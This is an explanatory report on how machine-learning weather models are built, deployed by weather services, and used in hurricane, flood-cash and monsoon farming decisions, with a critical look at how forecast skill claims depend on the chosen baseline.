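# Machine-learning weather forecasts in government and farm decisions: the risks of unchecked skill claims and how to check them

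## How weather forecasts are made, and what learned models change

For decades, national weather services have relied on physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid covering the globe. Learned weather models instead forecast by applying patterns learned from past weather data, and most contain no equations of motion. The first learned models to rival the best physics-based systems appeared around 2022, according to *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

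Several weather services now run learned models every day. Because the models are cheap to run, organisations that could never have afforded a forecasting system can run them too. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used two such models to tell some 38 million farmers when the monsoon rains were likely to arrive. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, whose tests guided the choice of those two models, argue in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) that most evaluations measure average accuracy and leave out what the people who receive a forecast have to decide. A ministry or water manager who reads that a new model "outperforms" the old one therefore has to ask how it was tested, which requires some understanding of how both kinds of model work.

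### From observations to a physics-based forecast

A forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere, which nobody knows exactly. Stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites measure it at scattered points and times, but a model needs a temperature, wind and humidity for every box of its grid. Weather services estimate these values by data assimilation. They take a short forecast from the previous run as a first guess and adjust it to fit the new observations, allowing for errors in both. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the present state made in real time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that serves 35 member and co-operating states, uses a version called 4D-Var. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the method in these terms.

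Where observations are dense, they dominate the analysis. Over ocean or land with few instruments, the analysis is largely the first guess, which comes from a model, so it can share the model's errors.

The analysis also arrives late. The newest one available is always between 6 and 12 hours old, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), their paper on Google's newest global model. ECMWF makes a global analysis every six hours, includes observations from up to three hours after the nominal time, and needs about three more hours to produce and publish the result.

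From there the physics-based model calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each grid box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from each new result until the forecast reaches two weeks or more. The model uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a grid box, such as individual clouds. Errors in the starting state grow with each repetition, so accuracy falls with lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes. Published tests often count lead time from the analysis instead. Rasp and colleagues point out that nobody ever uses a six-hour forecast counted this way, because global systems take roughly seven hours to deliver one.

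### Training and running a learned model

Developers need a long, uniform record of past weather to train a learned model. Old analyses are poorly suited to this on their own because weather services keep changing the models used to produce them. A reanalysis is more consistent because it reconstructs past weather by running one fixed version of a physics-based model and its assimilation system over the whole archive of observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, covers 1940 to the present, and ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* describes it as the default training data for most of the world's leading learned models. ECMWF started producing its successor, ERA6, in March 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

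Masiwal and colleagues give a general form for the training objective, which most purely data-driven models follow more or less closely:

$$\mathscr{L} = \| \mathscr{N}(x_i(t), b_i(t), \theta) - x_i(t + \Delta t) \|$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the state of the whole atmosphere in ERA5 at some past moment $t$, the $i$-th example in the training data. $b_i(t)$ represents outside influences, if the model uses any, such as incoming sunlight or sea-surface temperature. The neural network $\mathscr{N}$ turns these into a forecast for a short time $\Delta t$ later, often six hours, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the network. The double bars combine the differences between that forecast and the actual ERA5 state, over the whole globe, into a single number called the loss, which measures the size of the forecast's error. Training changes $\theta$ a little at a time to reduce the loss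 across all the examples.

Once training ends, $\theta$ stays fixed and the model forecasts with

$$x(t + \Delta t) = \mathscr{N}(x(t), b(t), \theta)$$

The model takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. For a longer forecast, it uses its own output as the next input to predict the state at twelve hours, then eighteen, and so on. A 15-day forecast takes 60 rounds. Only the first round starts from an estimate of the real atmosphere, and every later one starts from a prediction that already contains the errors of earlier rounds.

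Learned models are trained to keep errors small when averaged over the globe a few hours or days ahead. They are not trained to predict the date when the rains settle in over one district, so any skill at doing so is a by-product. Developers also have to keep forecasts from drifting over repeated steps, and one remedy is to train the model on its own output over several rounds. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) did this out to 72 hours, or 12 steps, when it upgraded its learned model AIGFS in July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). The same upgrade replaced a squared-error loss, which tends to blur forecasts at longer lead times.

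### Single forecasts, ensembles and hybrids

A deterministic forecast is a single predicted value or map, with no stated uncertainty. ECMWF's AIFS Single, a learned model that produces deterministic forecasts, first became operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025).

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, called members, from which users can compute probabilities. If 34 of 51 members predict rain in a district on Thursday, the raw probability of rain is 67%. Testing is needed to show whether it rains on 67% of the days given that probability. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, has 51 members that start from slightly different states. WeatherNext 3, which Google runs operationally, has 64 members and varies them by feeding random noise into the network.

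"Hybrid" covers at least three different constructions, and a buyer who meets the word in a product description should ask which one it means.

- Google's NeuralGCM, one of the two models behind the Indian forecasts, solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the processes too small for the grid.
- The Canadian weather service has a learned model, GEML, that steers a physics-based one. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced in May 2026 that this system was operational.
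- NOAA's HGEFS simply pools 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*.

### What learned models still take from physics-based systems

Most learned models replace only the part of forecasting that steps the atmosphere forward in time. They still need a physics-based system to turn observations into an analysis. ECMWF describes its operational AIFS as having a "hard dependency" on 4D-Var. Training depends on such analyses too. ECMWF used no observations to train AIFS ENS v2, the current version. It trained the model for 300,000 steps on ERA5 for 1979–2022, then fine-tuned it for 7,900 steps on more recent operational analyses. The fine-tuning is needed because ERA5 appears with a delay of some days, so a live forecast has to start from the real-time analysis, which differs from ERA5 in its details.

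A learned model can lose accuracy when the analysis it starts from changes. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, and with it the analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when the older AIFS was started from the new analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, although the model itself had not changed. Further fine-tuning on the new analyses removed the added error except for a small amount in the Arctic, and ECMWF switched both systems on the same day. An organisation that downloads a learned model and runs it on somebody else's analyses faces the same risk, and may not hear about the upgrade.

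Real-time data may also not match the inputs a learned model requires. For the 2025 monsoon season, Masiwal and colleagues started NeuralGCM from a US analysis that lacked two required cloud variables and had 33 vertical levels instead of 37. They derived the missing variables from a related one and interpolated the data to 37 levels. Their forecasts from 20 May looked much the same whether they started from real-time analyses or from ERA5, though closer checks showed some differences.

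Some newer models do without the analysis. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* introduced Aardvark Weather, which replaces the whole chain from observations to local forecast with one learned model. At ECMWF, McNally, Lessig and colleagues reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts from observations alone, with no physics-based model, analysis or reanalysis at any stage. By November 2026, a prototype of their approach, AI-DOP, was running daily in real time. It uses the latest 30 hours of observations, in six-hour windows, and can issue a forecast within minutes of the last observations arriving. So far it takes in only part of the available data, and it is not an operational product.

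WeatherNext 3 still starts from an ECMWF analysis but adds hourly satellite images, which are more recent. At 14:00 UTC, the newest analysis is from 06:00 and the newest image is from 13:00. The images let Google issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours, and Rasp and colleagues found that the hourly updates added two to three hours of lead time for rain.

### Accuracy and cost against physics-based models

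Verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to a stated baseline, such as the physics-based forecast already in use.

The best learned ensembles now clearly outperform physics-based ones on standard average scores. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of Google's learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on near-surface temperature over all land areas in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had 25% less error than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, and the older WeatherGen had 17% less, on a score that evaluates the whole ensemble. Ordinary statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's error by 14%. Most weather services already correct raw output before issuing forecasts, so they would still gain from switching, but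 by less than the 25% and 17% figures suggest.

The advantage of learned models extends to other variables and to long lead times. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) presents ATLAS, a family of models that outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble out to day 15 for most variables. The exception was the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about five and a half kilometres up, where the advantage had mostly disappeared after about 12 days. Learned models are also improving quickly. Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3 can forecast the upper air about six hours further ahead than its predecessor, little more than a year older, with the same accuracy, whereas forecasts traditionally gained one day per decade.

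These results come from short test periods. Wessel and colleagues tested one year of forecasts, and so did Rasp and colleagues for most of their results. Bröcker and colleagues urge caution about conclusions from evaluations of "one or a few years at best", for physics-based models as well as learned ones.

An average can also hide a weakness. NOAA's first AIGFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than its physics-based counterpart, but insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), which relays the agency's launch announcement, reports a degradation in forecasts of cyclone intensity. NOAA's *Change Log* rates the same version's intensity forecasts as comparable to the physics-based model's. The announcement is also inconsistent about the learned ensemble, AIGEFS. One passage says it adds 18 to 24 hours of skill over the physics-based ensemble, and another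 says the two are comparable. Both statements could be true if they refer to different variables or scores, but readers can't tell from the announcement whether they do.

There is much less doubt that learned models use less computing and energy to run. According to insideHPC, AIGFS makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs, and AIGEFS uses 9% of the computing its physics-based counterpart needs. ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS ENS produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, although on a coarser grid (31 km against 9 km). TechSpot relays a NOAA scientist's caveat that the agency's savings leave out the energy spent on training. The analysis also still has to be computed.

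Many learned models take little computing to run, so testers can produce hindcasts for decades of past weather. A hindcast is a forecast made today for a past date, using only data that would have been available then. Masiwal and colleagues produced hindcasts as far back as 1965 with the same model versions that a user would run live, whereas hindcasts from physics-based systems often come from a different configuration. But GenCast, an ensemble model from Google, needed around a hundred times more computing than the other learned models, and they ran it for only 20 of the 60 years.

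### Weather services that run learned models

ECMWF began running a learned model operationally in February 2025, and the US, German and Canadian services have followed. A model's announced launch date is not always the date it became operational. On 2 March 2026, Deutscher Wetterdienst's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026) presented the German service's model, AICON, as new, but operational runs had begun six months earlier, according to weather.us, a website that carries the model's output. The change in March was that the data became public.

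| Service | System | Kind | In operation since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single | deterministic | 25 February 2025; version 2 since 12 May 2026 | *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*; ECMWF |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS | ensemble of 51 | 1 July 2025; version 2 since 12 May 2026 | ECMWF; ECMWF |
| Deutscher Wetterdienst (Germany) | AICON | deterministic | 3 September 2025; data public since 2 March 2026 | weather.us |
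| NOAA (United States) | AIGFS | deterministic | December 2025; version 1.1 since 27 July 2026 | insideHPC; National Weather Service |
| NOAA (United States) | AIGEFS | ensemble of 31 | December 2025 | insideHPC |
| NOAA (United States) | HGEFS | 31 learned and 31 physics-based forecasts | December 2025 | insideHPC |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | physics-based model steered by GEML | hybrid | May 2026 | Environment and Climate Change Canada |

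All of these services still use their physics-based models. ECMWF runs its physics-based and learned models side by side, and calls the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for coupling the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. It also publishes AIFS and the software to run it for anyone to download, so a ministry or a company can produce its own forecasts from the same model without going through a weather service.

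## How learned forecasts enter decisions on farms, rivers and emergencies

A weather model produces a table of numbers, such as the millimetres of rain expected in each grid box over each six-hour period. Before a forecast reaches farmers and emergency managers, other people correct these numbers, choose what to publish and turn the result into a message. Each step can lose some of the model's accuracy or add a new error.

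### From model output to action

The first step is usually post-processing, the statistical correction of a model's output before release, which can determine whether a forecast is usable. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that ECMWF's learned model showed great promise on storm tracks in the 2025 hurricane season but badly underestimated the storms' strength. Its intensity forecasts were worse than climatology, a forecast made only from the historical record. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a light correction, which cut the intensity error by a factor of three when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. So far the correction covers only the deterministic model. Professional forecasters rely more on the ensemble, which still has the original error.

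Some uses of weather forecasts require further models. Flood forecasting, for example, requires a model that converts rain into river flow, and then a map of the land that the water would cover.

An agency or a company then decides what to issue. In most countries, the national weather service issues official warnings. In *Forecasting the Future*, an article for the World Meteorological Organization, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) want new suppliers to respect the weather service's "single authoritative voice". They expect human experts to keep reviewing warnings that affect life and property, even if routine forecasts become automatic. Private firms sell forecasts to agribusinesses and governments, or repackage them and earn money from advertising, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). Few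 firms can support themselves on farmers' subscriptions, because farmers pass forecasts on to their neighbours.

A warning must finally reach someone who can act on it. Floods struck Nepal on 26 August 2026, and by early September the toll was 987 dead and 3,916 missing. The warning system had faults that a better weather model would not have fixed. PreventionWeb's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* (2026) reports that the official text alerts arrived late, only in Nepali, and without location-specific guidance. Nepal's Department of Hydrology and Meteorology can issue a warning but has no legal authority to order an evacuation, and no law requires an evacuation in response to a forecast.

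### Hurricane tracks and evacuations

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) writes the official hurricane forecast, which state and local officials use to decide whether to evacuate, usually a few days before landfall. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the NHC began using Google's learned model in its official forecasts in 2025. In October 2026, that model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from its first forecasts of Hurricane Isaias, while conventional models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana. The storm came ashore near Destin, on the Panhandle.

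One storm is weak evidence, but Lowry published figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, that cover most of the season, up to 6 September 2026, in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google's model had smaller track errors than any other model in the comparison, and at five days it beat the NHC's own forecast by as much as 30%. Its intensity forecasts only matched the NHC's, and a corrected blend of several models did better than both. The comparison leaves out both of ECMWF's models, so it can't show which available model is best.

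Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, write that Google's three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, giving forecasters an extra day. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) repeated the claim in August, when the company released the model for anyone to use.

A missed forecast leaves people in the storm's path, while a false alarm empties towns and closes businesses unnecessarily. A predicted track that shifts every few hours can cause both errors, and average track error doesn't measure those shifts. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecast steady, because officials base expensive decisions on it. Google's model had by far the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts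 shifted far more than the NHC's. An official who acted on one run of Google's model might have had to reverse the decision six hours later.

### Cash before a flood

Google's Flood Hub publishes river forecasts from a learned model. According to Matias and Brandt, it covers around 150 countries, forecasts up to seven days ahead and includes rivers without gauges. Several charities and UN agencies now use flood forecasts to send people money before the water arrives, which is called anticipatory action.

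An early attempt went wrong. In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique for the second time, Google's forecasts showed rivers rising to dangerous levels. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, sent $225 to each of 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in all. Severe floods missed those villages but hit others nearby that the charity had not enrolled.

The model's developers had checked it against 50 years of government river levels, the only data available. But whether a particular village floods also depends on small differences in the ground and on flash floods from local rain. Enrolment was a separate problem, because GiveDirectly had signed up nobody far to the north, where it could see the cyclone would probably hit hardest. The false alarm wasted less money than the sum suggests, because 90% of the recipients had been through a significant flood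 in the previous year and could use the money anyway. But the people affected by the miss got no early help.

GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes the new method the charity used in Kogi State in 2024. JBA Global Resilience, a flood specialist firm, downloaded the Flood Hub forecasts and turned them into maps of flooded land. The charity paid when the maps showed at least 20% of a community's area under water, and its staff checked the forecasts every day against residents' reports of the water level. Between 29 August and 6 October, 3,250 people received $105 each, before the flood peaked on 21 October.

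According to the article's summary, more than 4,600 people received cash before the peak, but about 1,400 of them were paid three days after it. The other payments went out two to nearly eight weeks before the peak, much further ahead than Flood Hub can forecast, so they must have followed the early rise of the water rather than a forecast of the peak. All 53 communities flooded, but GiveDirectly had chosen them because they were among the most flood-prone in the state, so someone could have guessed correctly, without any model, that they would flood that season.

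In a larger scheme in Adamawa State, also in Nigeria, the government and UN agencies agreed on a forecast threshold in advance, which left little to decide when the forecast arrived. On 8 September 2025 the long-established Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki on the Benue River within five days. The World Food Programme's (WFP's) *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) reports that this crossed the threshold. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecast, according to Anticipation Hub (2025), and $7 million became available. WFP gave households about $135 each, enough to cover basic needs for a family of six.

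OCHA's *Nigeria*, the report of a later review, says the flood came as predicted. The scheme can draw on Flood Hub as well as GloFAS, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025), but WFP names only GloFAS in its account of the trigger, so the prediction should not be credited to a learned model. The scheme's coverage limited who received help more than the forecast did. According to WFP, the scheme covered four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region.

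An emergency plan triggered by forecasts costs money even if it is never activated. In Turkana, Kenya, the International Rescue Committee spent six months and roughly $112,000 registering 1,300 households and monitoring government forecasts for a drought or flood that did not come. In *The Price of Preparedness*, Labeille and Kirby (2026) ask whether this was a waste or a fair price for being ready.

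### Drought advice and chatbots

In agriculture the farmer usually decides, often weeks before the result is known. In June 2026 the monsoon stalled on its way inland, and India had about 38% less rain than normal. Amarnath, in *When El Niño stops being a probability*, describes SukhaRakshak AI, a tool that gives farmers in Marathwada, a dry part of Maharashtra, drought advice in their own languages before they commit to sowing. Amarnath was involved in the work, so the account is not an independent evaluation. The "AI" in such a product may refer to the advice, the weather forecast or both, and a ministry should ask which.

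If the advice misses a dry spell, farmers who sow can lose their seed and whatever else they have put into the field. If it warns of a dry spell that never comes, farmers who wait lose part of the growing season and some of their yield. Favorable forecasts also lead farmers to invest more. In a trial in Telangana, India, farmers planted more land and spent 34% more before harvest when they received a forecast of a longer season than they had expected, the Innovation Commission reports. Farmers who respond this way have more to lose if the forecast is wrong.

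Farmers in Maharashtra can also ask a chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, about local weather, pests and market prices by voice or text. It translates the question if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer for the farmer's village or district, with its source. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads within a few months. Kerala is building a similar platform with weather alerts and sowing advice.

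A chatbot can give bad advice from a good forecast. It may mishear a dialect word, pick the wrong district or retrieve yesterday's bulletin. It may also turn a 40% chance of a dry spell into an instruction to wait, which hides the uncertainty that the farmer needs to weigh. Testing the weather model will not reveal these errors, and neither will download counts, which measure demand. Somebody has to compare the chatbot's answers with the forecasts it used and with what a competent agronomist would have advised.

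Weather services may soon use similar tools. Jean and colleagues describe "intelligent advisors" in which one AI system interprets radar and satellite images, another drafts the bulletin and a third looks up protocols and past cases. They expect the advisors to work well if "properly designed and thoroughly tested".

### What counts as an unverified forecast

A forecast is unverified for a given use if nobody has tested it for that use by comparing forecasts of the relevant variable, at the relevant place and lead time, with what happened. The test can be done by the maker, the agency that issues the forecast or an outsider. The same model can therefore be well tested for one purpose and unverified for another.

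For its payments in Mozambique, GiveDirectly needed to know whether particular villages would flood three days later. The developers had tested forecasts of river levels, but in its account GiveDirectly mentions no test of flood forecasts for particular villages.

An unverified forecast may be excellent, whereas an inaccurate one has been tested and found to be poor, such as the hurricane intensities from ECMWF's learned model in 2025. Users are better off with a known fault than an unknown one because they can correct it or ignore that part of the output.

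A forecast that only its maker has tested has some verification, but a buyer should want someone else to repeat the test. Google's flood forecasts perform about as well as GloFAS, according to Google researchers cited in The Xylom's report on a GiveDirectly pilot in Bangladesh. The comparison may be sound, but Google chose the rivers, the years and the score. GiveDirectly planned its own check, comparing the forecasts with river-gauge readings from the national flood warning system.

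### The argument for deployment, premise by premise

People who want to put a learned model into use usually reason as follows, though they seldom write out every step:

1. The model beats the existing forecast on a benchmark, a standard test.
2. The benchmark resembles the intended use.
3. The advantage survives when the model runs in real time.
4. People who act on the forecast are better off.

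Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another.

Many published scores compare a model with a named baseline, and these can support the first premise. The Innovation Commission cites GraphCast, an earlier Google model that beat physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

A count like that gives little support to the second premise. An agency needs a test of the variable, place and lead time it cares about. Masiwal and colleagues ran one for India's monsoon onset. Most other uses still need such a test, and the Innovation Commission itself calls for a standard system of benchmarks based on users' needs.

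The third premise needs evidence from forecasts issued before the event, such as Franklin's hurricane figures. A model can lose its advantage when it runs in real time. ECMWF found that its older model lost accuracy because the analysis it started from had changed. River models have a further problem in use, because they receive forecast rain, with its errors, rather than a reconstruction of the rain that fell. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) describes a learned river-flow model that its developers trained on real weather forecasts as well as historical data, so that it would cope with operational conditions.

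The fourth premise is about people, so testing it requires comparing people who received the forecast with similar people who did not. The Innovation Commission counts six randomised trials of farmers' behaviour, five of which found that farmers changed what they did. In the sixth, in Maharashtra, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month that mixed weather with prices and crop advice, and they may have overlooked the forecasts. Four trials measured gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. Another trial, of a monsoon-onset forecast, found a 7% rise in food consumption.

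This is good evidence that forecasts can help farmers, but weaker evidence for any particular learned model. Several of the trials appeared before learned models could compete with physics-based ones, and the Innovation Commission does not say that learned models supplied the forecasts in any of them. A trial measures what people gained from a forecast of a certain accuracy. If a new forecast is worse for that place and purpose, farmers who trust it could lose money. The Commission's secretariat is also based in a University of Chicago laboratory that gave technical help to India's programme, so it has an interest in the argument.

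For flood payments, the outcome figures from Kogi are not enough to support the fourth premise. GiveDirectly reports that recipients' weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira and that the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. These are before-and-after figures with no stated comparison group, and recipients had also received a second payment of $210 after the flood. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* uses a stronger design, a randomised trial with 1,450 households in northeast Nigeria. Households that received cash before the shock took more protective steps than those paid afterwards, but their short-term spending on food and other goods was not significantly different. The trial therefore doesn't support the large welfare gains that the Kogi figures suggest.

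A correct warning can also reach people who lack the means to act on it. Pelumi and Ogunwumi (2026), in *From early warnings to anticipatory action*, write that flood forecasts in Nigeria have improved in recent years, but many families who know a flood is coming still can't take the necessary steps in time.

### Shared errors, lost trust and services that cannot test

Forecasters often have more confidence in a forecast when several models agree, but agreement is weaker evidence when the models learned from the same data. Most of the leading learned models were trained on ERA5, so if ERA5 misrepresents rainfall in some region, models from several suppliers may all make the same mistake there. Neighbouring countries that had bought from different companies would then be reassured by forecasts that agreed but were wrong. This is an inference from how the models are built, and how often it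 happens would need to be measured. The problem is not entirely new, since physics-based models also share observations and some methods. But an agency that wants a second opinion should ask whether the second model learned from different data.

In *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development*, Stéphane Hallegatte, the World Bank's chief climate economist, warns that isolated errors from automatic forecasts could quickly damage the credibility of the institutions behind them. He also reports that learned forecasts are so cheap to produce that several parallel forecasts and warnings already circulate in some countries, causing confusion and a general loss of trust in weather products. He names no country and gives no figures, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. If the problem is real, a bad forecast from one supplier could also make people ignore a good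 warning from another.

The countries with the most to gain may be the least able to check the forecasts suppliers offer them. Testing requires local observations, which poorer countries often lack, and staff who understand both weather and machine learning. Jean and colleagues warn that weather services building their own models will compete with large technology companies for such staff. They list as an open question how to make a model that works well in one region work in another. The World Bank adds that new private suppliers could draw money away from public agencies, which are often the only ones paying for basic observations. That would leave even less data for testing the suppliers' forecasts.

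The documented damage in the cases above is modest, and none of them shows that a learned forecast led to anyone losing their life or livelihood. In Mozambique a learned forecast helped send money to the wrong villages, but GiveDirectly does not report that the payments hurt anyone, and it could not have paid the villages that flooded because it hadn't enrolled them. The failures PreventionWeb describes in Nepal were in the alerts and the law, not in a learned model.

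### The cost of waiting

Holding back a useful forecast also does harm, though the harm is rarely seen as anyone's mistake. Before the United Nations declared famine in Somalia in July 2011, forecasters had issued increasingly grave warnings for 11 months. Most international help came only after the declaration, and the UN says the delay contributed to a death toll of nearly 260,000, as Labeille and Kirby recount. Those warnings did not come from learned models, and the failure was in acting on them, but the case shows what can happen when agencies wait for certainty. Less than half a percent of humanitarian funding is spent before a shock.

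Timely forecasts can also save money in ordinary years. The Innovation Commission cites a study in Bihar, India, in which flood forecasts issued two to four days ahead led people to prepare better and cut medical costs by 30%.

People in poorer countries often have less to fall back on. The World Bank calls the gap in weather data between poor and rich countries "immense" but doesn't quantify it, and a shortage of observations doesn't by itself show how much worse the forecasts are. Where observations are scarce, the usual question of whether a new model beats a good existing forecast can be the wrong one. On a river without a gauge or a local warning system, the alternative to Flood Hub may be no forecast at all.

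This is a serious argument for quickly deploying forecasts that are better than what people already have, but finding out whether a forecast is better requires a test. The test need not take years. The Innovation Commission says it is relatively straightforward to check how well openly available models predict the weather that matters to farmers in a given place, and many of these models can produce decades of hindcasts with little computing. Hallegatte recommends introducing new systems fast and retiring old ones slowly, so that comparing them can reveal errors in either.

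Decisions are hardest in places with no record to test the forecast against, but an agency there can still choose actions that do little damage if the forecast is wrong. Cash for families whose homes flood in most years is useful even when the river stays low. A mistaken evacuation or instruction to delay sowing does much more harm, so these actions need better evidence before anyone relies on the forecast.

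## What counts as skill: the baseline and the observations

To find out whether a new forecast is better than what people already have, a tester must choose a baseline, which is the forecast to beat, and a verification reference, which is the weather record treated as the truth. Changing either can turn a strong result into a weak one, even though the new forecast stays the same.

### The skill score

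Most skill claims rest on one ratio:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{forecast}}}{S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

$S$ is any score on which lower is better, such as an average error in degrees or the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, or 100%. A skill of 0 means the forecast did as well as the baseline, and a negative skill means it did worse.

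Testers commonly use four baselines:

- **Persistence** assumes that the weather will stay as it is. It is hard to beat an hour ahead and usually easy to beat a week ahead.
- **Static climatology** uses only the historical record for the place and date. It is weak for tomorrow but hard to beat at three weeks, when most forecasts have lost their accuracy.
- **An existing physics-based forecast** can serve as the baseline in its raw form, straight from the model.
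- **A post-processed forecast** is the same forecast after statistical correction.

The choice between the last two baselines can halve the claimed skill. WeatherNext 2 has a 25% advantage over ECMWF's raw ensemble on land temperature, as described earlier. Correction cut the raw ensemble's error by 14%, so WeatherNext 2's advantage over the corrected ensemble is 1 − 0.75/0.86, or about 13%. Both figures are correct, but a supplier is more likely to quote the 25%. Bröcker and colleagues point out that anyone who provides forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, and that "objective" scores don't remove that incentive.

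A fairer test post-processes both forecasts, since a buyer could do this to the learned one too. Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, did this for a region where the raw physics-based forecast is a very weak baseline. Their climatology consisted of 651 past rainfall records from the same time of year. Averaged over the region, ECMWF's raw ensemble was worse than this climatology after two to three days for daily rain, and after less than a day for six-hour totals. A learned model could therefore beat ECMWF's raw rain forecast at five days and still be less useful than climatology.

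Statistical correction removed most of the differences between the forecasts. One correction method, isotonic distributional regression, learns from past cases how much rain fell after each forecast amount. After correction, ECMWF's ensemble and two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, had similar scores, and all three beat climatology out to seven days. GraphCast had a slightly better regional average, mostly because of its scores over the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. Over the densely populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda, the physics-based forecast corrected by a neural network did better. A ministry in Nairobi should therefore check the map of local scores before the regional average.

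A baseline can also be harder to beat in some years than in others. Masiwal and colleagues found that models looked more skilful at predicting monsoon onset when the test included 1965–1978 as well as 2019–2024, because climatology's average error was about a day larger in the longer test. In 2025, when the monsoon stalled after an early start, the blended forecast that India sent to farmers was about as accurate as in a typical year, but its skill over climatology was unusually high because climatology did so badly. Since the choice of test years affects how hard the baseline is to beat, a skill score should be reported with the raw scores for both the forecast and the baseline.

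### What a farmer already knows in late June

Static climatology has a flaw for events that happen once a season, such as monsoon onset. If the rains in an area usually start in mid-June but have not started by June 26, it still gives most of its probability to dates that have already passed, even though local farmers know the rains did not start then.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a baseline with this knowledge in it, which they call the evolving-expectations model. It starts from the smoothed distribution of past onset dates at a place, taken from more than a century of Indian rain-gauge records. On each forecast date $t$ without an onset, it discards the part of the distribution before $t$ and rescales the rest:

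$$P(\text{onset next week} \mid \text{none by } t) = \frac{F(t+7) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

$F(t)$ is the share of the historical distribution that falls on or before date $t$. For an area around 18°N, static climatology gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If the rains have not begun by 26 June, the evolving-expectations model gives 42%. These figures imply that about 21% of the historical distribution lies after 26 June.

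This difference can look like forecasting skill. Suppose that 42% is the true frequency, so that in such years the rains start in the following week 42% of the time. A forecaster who always gives 42% has an expected Brier score of

$$0.42 \times (1-0.42)^2 + 0.58 \times 0.42^2 \approx 0.244$$

and a forecaster who always gives 9% has

$$0.42 \times (1-0.09)^2 + 0.58 \times 0.09^2 \approx 0.353$$

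The first forecaster's skill against the second is 1 − 0.244/0.353, or about 31%. The first forecaster has no weather model and no new information about the coming week, and knows only that it hasn't rained properly yet. Late June is an extreme case. Over the 2000–2024 seasons, the evolving-expectations model beat static climatology by about 10 percentage points of skill at a lead time of one week, which is still enough to make a useless product look skillful.

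The learned models did not consistently beat the fairer baseline, the evolving-expectations model. NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident and scored worse than the baseline. Calibration helped, but the calibrated forecasts still scored worse on some measures at longer lead times, and when Aitken and colleagues pooled all lead times out to four weeks. They conclude that the learned models' onset forecasts do not, on their own, meet their standard for release beyond one week.

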